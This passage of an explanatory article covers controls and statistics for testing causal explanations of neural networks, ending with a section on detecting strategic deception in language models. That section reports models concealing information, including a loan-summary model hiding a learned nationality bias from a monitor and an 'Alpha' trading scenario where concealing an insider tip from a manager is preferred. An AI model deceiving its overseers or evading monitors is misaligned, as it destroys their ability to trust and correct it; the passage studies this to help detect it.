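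For the control, they trained DAS to produce unrelated words. In a task where the model should choose "he" or "she", for example, the targets became "dog" and "give". They then subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one. The table shows the averages for the largest model.

| How the direction was chosen | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
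| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Largest variation in activations | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had almost three times the probe's effect before the subtraction, but a smaller effect than the probe afterwards. The probe also had the larger effect after the subtraction in every other model with at least 160 million parameters. The subtraction raises the probe's figure in the table because swaps along its direction sometimes moved the arbitrary words the wrong way.

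DAS can succeed on the control task by mixing a direction that separates masculine from feminine sentences with another that raises the score of one arbitrary word over the other. It is the only method trained on the model's outputs, so only it can search for such a mixture. This doesn't prove that DAS used one on the real task, where a genuine pathway was available. Subtracting the control score from the real-task score is a fair way to compare methods, but it can't show how much of one direction's effect is genuine.

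DAS also had an effect in an untrained Pythia model. This is compatible with the low scores on random BERT, because CausalGym's measure detects probability shifts too small to change the answer. A random-weight control should therefore use the same measure as the main result.

### Random directions and subspaces

A random direction had an effect of at most 0.05 in every Pythia model, but this is an easy control to beat. On average, swapping a random subspace with *k* of an activation's *d* dimensions transfers *k/d* of the squared difference between base and source. That is 0.02 per cent for one direction out of 4,096, but a third for 256 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which could be enough to change some answers. The random subspace used as a control must therefore be the same size as the learned one. On the price-tagging task, random rotations reached about 60 per cent for two of the causal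 models.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, also used a harder control. They asked language models causal questions whose prompts contradicted common sense, for instance by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a direction that distinguishes pairs of questions with opposite answers. Removing it reduced the difference between the model's outputs on 30 such pairs by 96 per cent. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, but removing a direction derived in the same way from questions about made-up things reduced the difference by 32 per cent. The second control is more informative because that direction also came from real differences between prompts.

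The direction passed both controls for removal, but swapping along it raised the model's accuracy only from 50.0 to 51.2 per cent, a gain of one question out of 80. Swapping along the direction from made-up questions gave the same gain. Without that comparison, a researcher might have taken the gain for a weak effect.

### A random source

Replacing an activation can change the answer just by disturbing the network. A researcher can check for this by copying in the activation from an unrelated input.

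Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the last token's activation with one from a common-sense question it had answered correctly. They matched the causal structure of the two questions where they could. The model then answered 24 of the 42 correctly, or 57.1 per cent. With a random question as the source, it answered 13 correctly, or 31.0 per cent. Copying in each question's own activation changed nothing, which confirms that the procedure itself had no effect.

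The control matters here because these are yes-or-no questions that the model got wrong, so any swap that changes the answer makes it right. A swap that made the answers random would score 50 per cent. The 26-point difference between the sources is also uncertain, by about 20 points in either direction, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

A larger problem is that Ding and Zhang made the swap at the last token after the model's last layer, where it always transfers the source's answer. The 57.1 per cent figure is therefore the share of matched sources that happened to have the answer the base question needed. Researchers can't detect this by using a random source as a control.

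### Whole activations and other attributes

If the base and source differ only in the variable under test, swapping the whole activation gives a natural ceiling for the effect of swapping any subspace of it. If they differ in other ways too, the full swap should also change things that stay the same under the explanation.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this into a test with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. Suppose a subspace is supposed to hold a city's continent. Copying it from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". Copying it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as predicted, *Iso* is the share that leave the other attributes alone, and the final score is

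$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso})$$

The table gives this score for Llama2-7B at each method's best layer. Huang and colleagues tested some subspaces on new cities and other entities, and others on new prompt wordings.

| What they swapped | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
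| Selected coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS subspace trained on both goals | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a swap that did nothing would score about 50 per cent, more than the whole activation or the sparse autoencoder. It would have a Cause of 0 but an Iso of about 100 per cent, since the test uses questions that the model already answers correctly.

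Ordinary DAS rewards only a change in the target attribute. Intervening on a subspace it learned for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. The version in the last row also rewards leaving other attributes unchanged, and it separated most attributes. But no method separated a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, possibly because the model may not store these attributes in separate subspaces.

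### Comparing methods on the same tasks

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes part of RAVEL alongside the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The table lists selected IIA scores, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

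| Variable and model | DAS | Selected coordinates | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of correct option, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of correct option, Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the answer, Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| City's continent, Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
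| Carry in addition, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry in addition, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average on most variables. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since only DAS used the causal model to learn its directions. The other methods used the causal model only to choose among directions they already had. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's plain coordinates, which the benchmark calls neurons, and often did worse. The autoencoders were public ones trained on general text, so others might do better.

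The other columns should be compared with the last one. Swapping the whole activation at Gemma's best layer scored 100 per cent for the letter of the answer, so the 97 per cent for DAS is no evidence that it isolated anything. The position of the correct option is a better test, because swapping the whole activation also brings in the source's letter. On that test, DAS beat the whole-activation swap by 16 points in Gemma and 23 in Llama.

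No method clearly found the carry in Gemma, where Mueller and colleagues reported chance-level results. They suggest that the model may not use a carry, or may store it nonlinearly. Other researchers can submit new methods to MIB's public leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set. Muratore and Mathis's 2026 method roughly matched DAS on MIB's position variable.

### Networks with a known algorithm

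Low scores need a control too. When every method fails to find the carry, a researcher can't tell whether it is absent or the methods can't detect it. The researcher can test the methods on a positive control, which is a network known to contain the carry. If a method also fails there, its failure on the original network is only weak evidence that the carry is absent.

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, produces such networks. It uses the same kind of loss as DAS, but gradient descent changes the network's weights, which DAS leaves fixed. The researcher chooses which part of the network should hold each variable, and training continues until swaps there have the predicted effects. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies this method to networks that predict the blood sugar of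 people with type 1 diabetes. It notes that a loss of zero guarantees that the causal model is an abstraction of the network, though the guarantee covers only the swaps included in the loss.

*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, a tool called Tracr first converted a program directly into a transformer's weights. The researchers then trained a new transformer to have the same circuit, using a variant of interchange intervention training. The last transformer has six layers with four attention heads each and performs a simplified version of the Mary and John task.

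Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for MIB and used it to compare methods that rank connections by importance. They scored each method by how often it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so random rankings should score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by swapping it alone, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 that random rankings got in practice. This method was slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may have lowered its score. They add that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. On GPT-2 small, where nobody designed the circuit, swapping connections one at a time was among the best methods for finding connections that reproduce the model's behaviour.

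A method that finds every variable in the positive controls may still miss variables in a normal language model. The controls are built with interchange intervention training, which rewards a network for putting variables where swaps can reach them, and ordinary training does not.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found small regions of its brain whose activity appeared to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of regions without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

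*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with DAS if they try many layers, positions and runs and report the best score. With 64 test pairs and a true success rate of 50 per cent, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points. The best of 20 independent scores will then average about 62 per cent.

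The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis, including the search for the best place, on many networks that lack the mechanism. If *B* is the number of such networks, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of them that score at least as high as the real network}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network's score, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. Sheng's comparison used only one random BERT, so its p-value could not have been below 0.5, despite the large gap between 39 and 95 per cent.

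The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still passes on much of the information in its input words, and both probes and DAS can use that information.

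What the test shows depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising all of them shows whether training matters at all, while randomising one block of layers shows whether those layers matter. The researcher can also use a checkpoint from early in training, before the network could do the task. Some of these controls take little compute even for large models, because they don't require retraining.

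The paper calls random networks "a low bar", because an explanation can beat them without being the only one that fits. Its example is a circuit in which either of two parts is enough to produce the output. Deleting one part at a time can't show whether the first part, the second, or both produce the output, however much data the researcher collects. Swaps can distinguish these cases in a circuit this small, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which swap to try.

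### Controls and typical results

| Control | Rival account | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The search would succeed in any network of this size | 36–39% in BERT, against 95% when trained |
| Random top layers only | The search pushes information through layers that don't normally use it | 68–70% in BERT |
| Shuffled labels or invented variables | The search memorised its training pairs | 50–51% |
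| Plausible rival causal model | Another explanation fits about as well | 93–96%, against 96–100% for the favoured one |
| Arbitrary output words | The search can attach any words to the variable | DAS effect falls from 9.95 to 2.48 |
| Direction of equal size | Removing any direction would do the same | 0–32% reduction, against 96% |
| Random source | Any disturbance would change the answer | 31%, against 57% for a matched source |
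| Whole activation | Copying everything works just as well | 77%, against 93% for DAS, on option position in Gemma |
| Other attributes | The swap changes more than the variable | 57% for DAS, where doing nothing scores about 50% |
| Known algorithm | The method misses what is there | Between 0.28 and 0.81, where chance is 0.5 |

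## From a score to a degree of confidence

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 95 per cent covers only the swaps the researcher ran. How much it should raise confidence in the explanation depends on how many swaps there were, whether the failures cluster on certain inputs, and how often a wrong explanation would score as high.

### Sampling error

If a researcher draws *n* base and source pairs at random and accepts a probability δ of being wrong, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, guarantees that the true IIA lies within

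$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. With δ at 5 per cent, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 swaps and 17 points for 64. Researchers typically report an IIA as a single number without any margin, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out.

The formula assumes that the researcher chose *n* in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they come in, stop if the score is high enough and carry on if it isn't. Each look is another chance to stop on a score that is high by luck, so with ten evenly spaced looks, a test designed to be wrong 5 per cent of the time is wrong about 19 per cent of the time.

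*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that stay valid however often the researcher looks at the results. The simplest version divides the permitted error, δ, among all possible looks, with 6δ/(π²*n*²) for the look after swap *n*. These shares add up to δ even if the testing never ends. This widens the margin, which after 1,000 swaps is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. To rule out a true IIA of 90 per cent or less, imagine starting with a stake of 1 and betting that each swap will succeed. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, a success multiplies the stake by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the true IIA were exactly 90 per cent, the bet would be fair:

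$$0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$$

In a fair game, a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it does, the researcher can stop and reject the hypothesis that the IIA is 90 per cent or lower, with a 5 per cent risk of error. Reaching 20 takes 62 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 12 to the number of successes needed. Asiaee's procedure, which adjusts the bet as results arrive, needed 64 swaps to confirm that an exact copy of a network had an IIA of at least 90 per cent, while the simplest version needed 889.

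These bounds apply only to the kind of swap the researcher sampled. In one of Asiaee's experiments, the network recognised handwritten digits, and the explanation was a smaller version of it that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The IIA was 99.0 per cent when each of these neurons had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. More data would not close this gap, because each figure is correct for its own kind of swap.

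A researcher may also look for failures by running more of the swaps that look likely to fail. This would normally bias the score, but Asiaee corrects for it by giving less weight to swaps that were made more likely to be chosen. In two small trials, this targeted sampling needed more swaps to reach a conclusion than random sampling did, so its main use is to find counterexamples without biasing the score.

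### Where the failures fall

An IIA of 80 per cent could mean that an explanation is right for four fifths of inputs, or that it is roughly right for all of them. Suppose we test two networks by swapping between every pair of 1,000 inputs. In the first, swaps always succeed if the base is one of 800 particular inputs and always fail otherwise. In the second, every swap has an 80 per cent chance of success. Someone who knows which 800 inputs work can rely fully on the explanation of the first network whenever the base is one of them, but no single prediction about the second network is more than 80 per cent reliable.

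*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by treating each input as a point in a graph and connecting two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. The method then searches for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are connected. In the example, about 64 per cent of all pairs would be connected in either network. But the first network would have a fully connected group of 800 inputs, while the largest such group in the second would have only about 20. A small group in which every swap succeeds is therefore not evidence of anything, since chance alone would produce one.

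Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of graph in their 2021 paper, but they required every pair in a group to be connected, so a single failed swap could exclude an input. Li and colleagues relax this requirement and also train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group. The classifier matters because the search chose the group because its swaps tended to succeed, which inflates the score on the original inputs.

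One of their tasks was to answer "true" if "(A and B) or C" holds, where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. They trained GPT-2 small on it, then used DAS to look for the final answer. At one site the IIA was about 78 per cent. Swaps there worked well when "A and B" had the same truth value in both inputs but poorly when it differed, because the site held only C.

A short calculation shows why this wrong explanation did so well. A, B and C are each true half the time. If C is true in the source, the final answer there is true as well, so both explanations predict "true". If C is false in the source, they agree only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 10 cases out of 16. A site that held only C would therefore score

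$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{10}{16} = 81\%$$

on the test for the final answer. So the 78 per cent did not mean that the explanation was nearly right. It named the wrong variable, one that often gives the same result as the right one.

In another task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who filled a particular container. The explanation being tested was that the model tracks the position of the relevant sentence and looks up the name there. Only 24 per cent of pairs were connected. The good group was mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one. A classifier using only the sentence's position picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90 per cent, and one using the model's internal features reached 98 per cent. The explanation does hold fully here, but only for part of the task.

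In the third result, Li and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B to hold the language spoken in a city, and its IIA on new pairs was 14.3 per cent. When both cities came from the same group, either English-speaking or Spanish-speaking, it was about 98 per cent. But swapping the language between two such cities should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would also pass that test. Li and colleagues rightly treat the overall result as a failure of the subspace. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues guarded against such groups by requiring at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer. Measuring the IIA only on pairs of that kind would be a stronger safeguard.

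Restricting an explanation to fewer inputs can also make it more accurate. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation that passes 70 per cent of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They assign different inputs to different causal models, and leave the remaining inputs to a trivial one that specifies no intermediate steps. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, some single explanations reached an IIA of 100 per cent on half the inputs or fewer, while combinations of two did so on 75 or 88 per cent. When they required an IIA of only 80 per cent, every explanation covered all the inputs, so that threshold would not have ruled out any of them.

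### What a pass is worth

To decide how much to believe an explanation after it passes a test, one needs the probability that a wrong explanation would have passed too. Bayes' rule combines this with the belief held beforehand. If E is the claim that the explanation is true, then

$$\frac{P(E\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }E\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid E)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }E)}$$

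The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the test result should change nobody's mind.

In an invented example, a researcher starts with 20 per cent confidence in an explanation, or odds of 1 to 4. A true explanation would pass the test 90 per cent of the time. The same IIA could raise the researcher's confidence by different amounts, depending on how often a false explanation would pass. If a false one would pass 30 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3, so a pass raises the odds to 3 to 4 and confidence to 43 per cent. If a false one would pass only 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 18, so a pass raises the odds to 18 to 4 and confidence to 82 per cent.

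The false-pass rate is estimated from controls, so it has a margin of error too. If a researcher runs the whole procedure on 20 networks that lack the variable and none of them passes, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. At that rate, belief would rise only to 62 per cent.

The starting figure of 20 per cent is a judgement, and others may choose a different one. With a ratio of 18, a starting confidence of 5 per cent would rise to 49 per cent, and one of 50 per cent would rise to 95 per cent. If researchers publish the two pass rates, readers can do this calculation from their own starting point.

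### Searching many settings

Before Pîslar and colleagues combined any causal models, they used DAS to look for intermediate sums in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. They searched 12 layers with subspaces of three sizes, which makes 36 settings for each causal model. Imagine that a wrong explanation has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing in each setting. The chance that it passes in at least one is

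$$1 - 0.95^{36} = 84\%$$

Even if a true explanation were certain to pass in at least one setting, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.84, or about 1.2. A researcher who started with 20 per cent confidence in the explanation and reported the best setting should therefore end with no more than 23 per cent, so the best result by itself is very weak evidence.

The researcher can fix this by testing the winning setting once more on new pairs, though this guards only against luck, not against a dormant pathway. If a wrong explanation would pass that single test 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 18 again. The researcher can instead make each setting's test stricter. Allowing a false-pass rate of 0.14 per cent for each of the 36 settings keeps the total below 5 per cent. Asiaee suggests the same correction for confidence bounds.

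Real settings are not independent, since neighbouring layers of a network are similar. Pîslar and colleagues also found similar results for all three sizes, so the true figure in a search like theirs would be below 84 per cent. They published the scores for every layer rather than only the best, so readers can see whether a high score is isolated or part of a pattern.

### Which rivals count as false

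An explanation can be false in many ways, each with its own chance of passing. The false-pass rate is the average of these chances, weighted by how plausible each possibility is. The table continues the invented example with a true explanation that passes 90 per cent of the time.

| If the explanation is false, then | Probability | Chance of passing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network doesn't contain the variable | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
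| The site holds a related variable | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| The swap uses a dormant pathway | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 18.5% |

With a false-pass rate of 18.5 per cent, a pass raises confidence in the hypothesis from 20 to 55 per cent. A researcher who considered only the first row, perhaps because the only control was a random network, would use a rate of 1 per cent and conclude 96 per cent. The explanations this researcher left out are the most likely alternatives after the pass, with a 29 per cent chance that the site holds a related variable and a 15 per cent chance of a dormant pathway, compared with a 1 per cent chance that the variable is absent. The next experiment should therefore use swaps for which the related variable would produce a different answer from the proposed one.

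*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar proposal in general terms. It recommends spreading belief over all candidate explanations and choosing the interventions that would most reduce the uncertainty. If several explanations fit every result, belief rightly stays divided among them.

The paper also separates four kinds of failure. An explanation's score may be due to luck, the explanation may fit the network badly, it may fit well but no better than an incompatible one, or the experiment may have measured something other than what the claim is about. More swaps of the same kind would reduce the role of luck and measure a bad fit more precisely, but they wouldn't rule out an incompatible explanation that predicts the same results or correct a mismatch between the measurement and the claim.

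The wording of the claim determines which rivals belong in the table. The pair of word identities that BERT stored is a rival to the claim that BERT stores the entailment relation itself, but not to the claim that swapping this site has the same effect as swapping the relation. A dormant pathway is a rival only if the claim is about ordinary runs.

### Repeating the same kind of swap

The likelihood ratios from successful swaps can be multiplied only if the results are independent, both when the explanation is true and when it is false. If they are, two tests with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 9 and raise belief from 20 to 69 per cent, and ten such tests would raise it from 20 to above 99.9 per cent.

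Tests of the same kind are rarely independent. A wrong explanation that passes one test usually predicts the right answer for that kind of swap, so it will pass the next test of the same kind too. The value of a second test depends on how many of the wrong explanations that survived the first would fail it. If almost none would, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and belief stays at about 43 per cent. If half of them would fail a different kind of test, and a true explanation would still pass 90 per cent of the time, belief rises to 57 per cent. Digit labels were a test of this different kind for Muratore and Mathis's subspaces, which had passed every swap with lowercase labels.

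Running many similar swaps is still useful because it gives a precise score. But an IIA of 99 per cent with a margin of 1 point is better treated as one accurate measurement than as a thousand confirmations. Asiaee likewise says that the confidence bounds show how well a researcher has estimated the score, not whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

### Levels of causal claim

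Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks into the three levels of Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** a probe can predict from this layer's activations whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing these activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
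- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt that the model did answer, a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching and DAS on the second level. They argue that DAS tests whether a pattern holds across many pairs of inputs. A counterfactual claim about a single run also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed in that run.

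This last requirement seems too strict for the simplest counterfactuals about neural networks. In medicine, nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same input with the same weights and change only one activation. Geiger and colleagues made this point in 2021, describing neural networks as completely closed and controlled systems in which the usual problem of unobserved causes does not arise. If copying in an activation from the Colosseum prompt changes "Paris" to "Rome", the model would have answered "Rome" in that run with that activation.

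The difficulty arises again when the claim is about a causal variable instead of an activation. The claim that the model would have said "Rome" if it had represented the landmark as the Colosseum depends on the alignment map, and rerunning the network can't confirm that the map is right.

Researchers often also conclude from a swap that the network needs the site, or that the site is the only mechanism, and Joshi and colleagues are more convincing when they question these conclusions. A swap can show that changing one site is sufficient to change the answer, but another route might produce the same behaviour without that site, and other sites might pass the same test. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Joshi and colleagues recommend both restoring and breaking the behaviour, as a practical step towards showing necessity. To show that a mechanism is unique, researchers have to rule out the alternatives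 separately.

In the odds calculation, a stronger claim puts more rival explanations on the "false" side. For example, a backup route is compatible with "swapping this site changes the answer" but counts against "the network needs this site". The same successful swap can therefore justify high confidence in the first claim and very little in the second.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They found that a reader could take between 47 and 54 per cent of them as higher-level claims than the method supported, depending on how the study treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models classified the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the level of the wording, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study also counted "may encode" as "encodes", so its figures measure how a hurried reader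 could understand the papers and don't show that half of the findings are wrong.

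## Testing for deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A language model can also give a false answer because it is mistaken, following an instruction in the prompt to answer falsely, or playing a character. The wording may be identical in every case, so a swap test for deception has to target the variables that lead to the answer.

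### The variables behind a lie

Suppose a language model plays a game in which one of two boxes, left or right, contains a prize. The prompt tells the model which box it is, and a listener who hasn't looked inside asks where to find the prize. The listener is either the model's partner or its rival. A causal model of deception needs a variable for what the model takes to be true and another for whether a false answer would usefully mislead the listener:

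```
T = the box that the model takes to hold the prize
M = (the listener doesn't know where the prize is)
    and (misleading the listener would serve the objective)
report = the other box if M, otherwise T
```

When the prize is on the left and a rival is listening, T is "left", M is true and the report is "right". This run is the base in the table, which shows what the causal model predicts for three sources.

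| Source | Source's own report | After swapping T | After swapping M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize right, partner | right | left | left |
| Prize right, rival | left | left | right |
| Prize left, partner | left | right | left |

As with AABC and DEFF, the answer predicted for the first source differs from what the model reports in either run without a swap. Together, the three sources also distinguish T and M from each other and from a site that holds only the report or nothing the model uses.

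Testing each rival explanation requires a separate pair of inputs. In the next table, the model again outputs "right" in the base run, although the prize is on the left.

| Rival explanation | How the source differs from the base | Swap | Deception predicts | Rival predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The listener is a partner, and the model answers correctly | T | right | left |
| Following an order to name the wrong box | The order is the same, but the listener has already looked inside | M | left | right |
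| Reflex to the word "rival" | The word is the same, but the listener has already looked inside | M | left | right |
| Role-play | The scene is the same, but the reader already has the script | M | left | right |

If the model had misread the base prompt, copying in the correct location would fix its report. A deceptive model already has the correct location, so the same swap changes nothing. To distinguish deception from following an order or reacting to a trigger word, the researcher keeps that order or word in both prompts and changes only what the listener knows.

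Role-play is harder to separate from deception. A character in a story can adjust its lies to what the other characters know, so changing a fictional listener's knowledge would have the same effect whether or not the model was trying to mislead anyone real. The two inputs therefore have to differ in whether someone outside the story could be misled. Adding that information may change how the model interprets the whole scene, so this is the least well controlled of the four comparisons.

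### Why the labels are hard to obtain

To score these swaps, a researcher has to know the values of T and M in both runs. In the equality task, the researcher can work out the variables' values from the letters. Muratore and Mathis instead took a variable's value from the model's own answers, but a researcher can't get T this way from a model that may be lying.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One difficulty is deciding whether the behaviour is strategic. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will conclude. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may or may not be acting strategically. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining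 opens the door.

The same ambiguity arises with a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. This could reflect a plan to hide the bias, or only a habit of writing harsher summaries of those applicants, in which case there is no M to find.

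Role-play creates another labelling problem. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance and described the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK labels this as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer models mostly said they were implausible, though the question may have drawn attention to the prompts' artificiality.

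Gemma 3 27B gave a clearer case of a misleading label. The prompt asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would not have added the explanation. It seems more likely that Gemma was combining a refusal with the instruction to give one letter.

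T can also change in response to a prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini usually kept saying it was Qwen even when they invited it to stop role-playing, whereas the same invitation almost always ended the roles in the MASK prompts. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini took to be true about itself. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said "I am Qwen", even though it would have said otherwise in another conversation.

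They considered five ways around these problems and found none sufficient. A researcher could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but would still have to establish what the model believed. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are usually clear when it states an intention to deceive, but any unstated deception gets labelled honest. Training a belief into a model still requires checking that the training worked. A model's actions in realistic settings are better evidence of what it believes, but they also have more possible explanations. Detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but nobody can test whether they do without examples of it.

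A swap test could avoid part of the difficulty by locating T in cases that are easy to label. In the box game, a researcher could train a subspace for T using only runs with a partner, then apply it unchanged to runs with a rival. Copying in "right" should then make the model report "left". This reversal would be good evidence that the model tracks the true location while misreporting it. The test assumes that T stays in the same subspace when the situation changes, which may not be true. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona they have adopted.

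### Four mistaken inferences

Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) begins with a system that generates statements by tossing two coins. One coin determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and won't admit it. This output looks deceitful, but nothing in the system depends on the user being misled.

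Shkolnikov names four mistaken inferences that such behaviour invites, and tests each on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Most of the measurements use the models' scores for fixed answers, before either model selects one. For a deceptive answer D and a truthful answer H, the preference for deception is

$$q = \frac{P(D)}{P(D)+P(H)}$$

**Deferred commitment** is the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier hidden choice. Shkolnikov gave models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run contained the same text and therefore the same activations, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. Swapping activations between two runs would change nothing. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt had stated a secret choice, the models gave it about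 99.9 per cent of the probability. The models can therefore retain a secret, but asking about one doesn't show that it existed beforehand. Yifan Luo and others had interpreted similar changing answers as drift in a model's beliefs.

**Selection misattribution** is the error of treating the answer a model gave as the answer it preferred. Language models often sample their answers, so they sometimes give one to which they assigned a low probability. Shkolnikov asked yes-or-no questions about an equipment log in the prompt. The sampling settings ruled out the false answer in most states, leaving it possible in 123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of these false answers came when the model preferred the true one. A swap test can avoid this problem by comparing the answers' probabilities rather than sampled text.

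**Utility misattribution** is the mistake of assuming that a model prefers a false answer because it would mislead someone. To test for this mistake, Shkolnikov adapted a stock-trading scenario by Scheurer and others. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version Amy knows only what Alpha reported about the trade's origin, while in the other she has already read the tip.

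With money made irrelevant to the answer, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when Amy didn't know. This is direct evidence that the recipient's information affects the preferred answer, as the first half of M requires. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording:

| Question | Answer that conceals | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
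| Positive, such as whether non-public information arrived | No | +59 points | +25 points |
| Negative, such as whether the merger was unknown | Yes | +8 points | +1 point |

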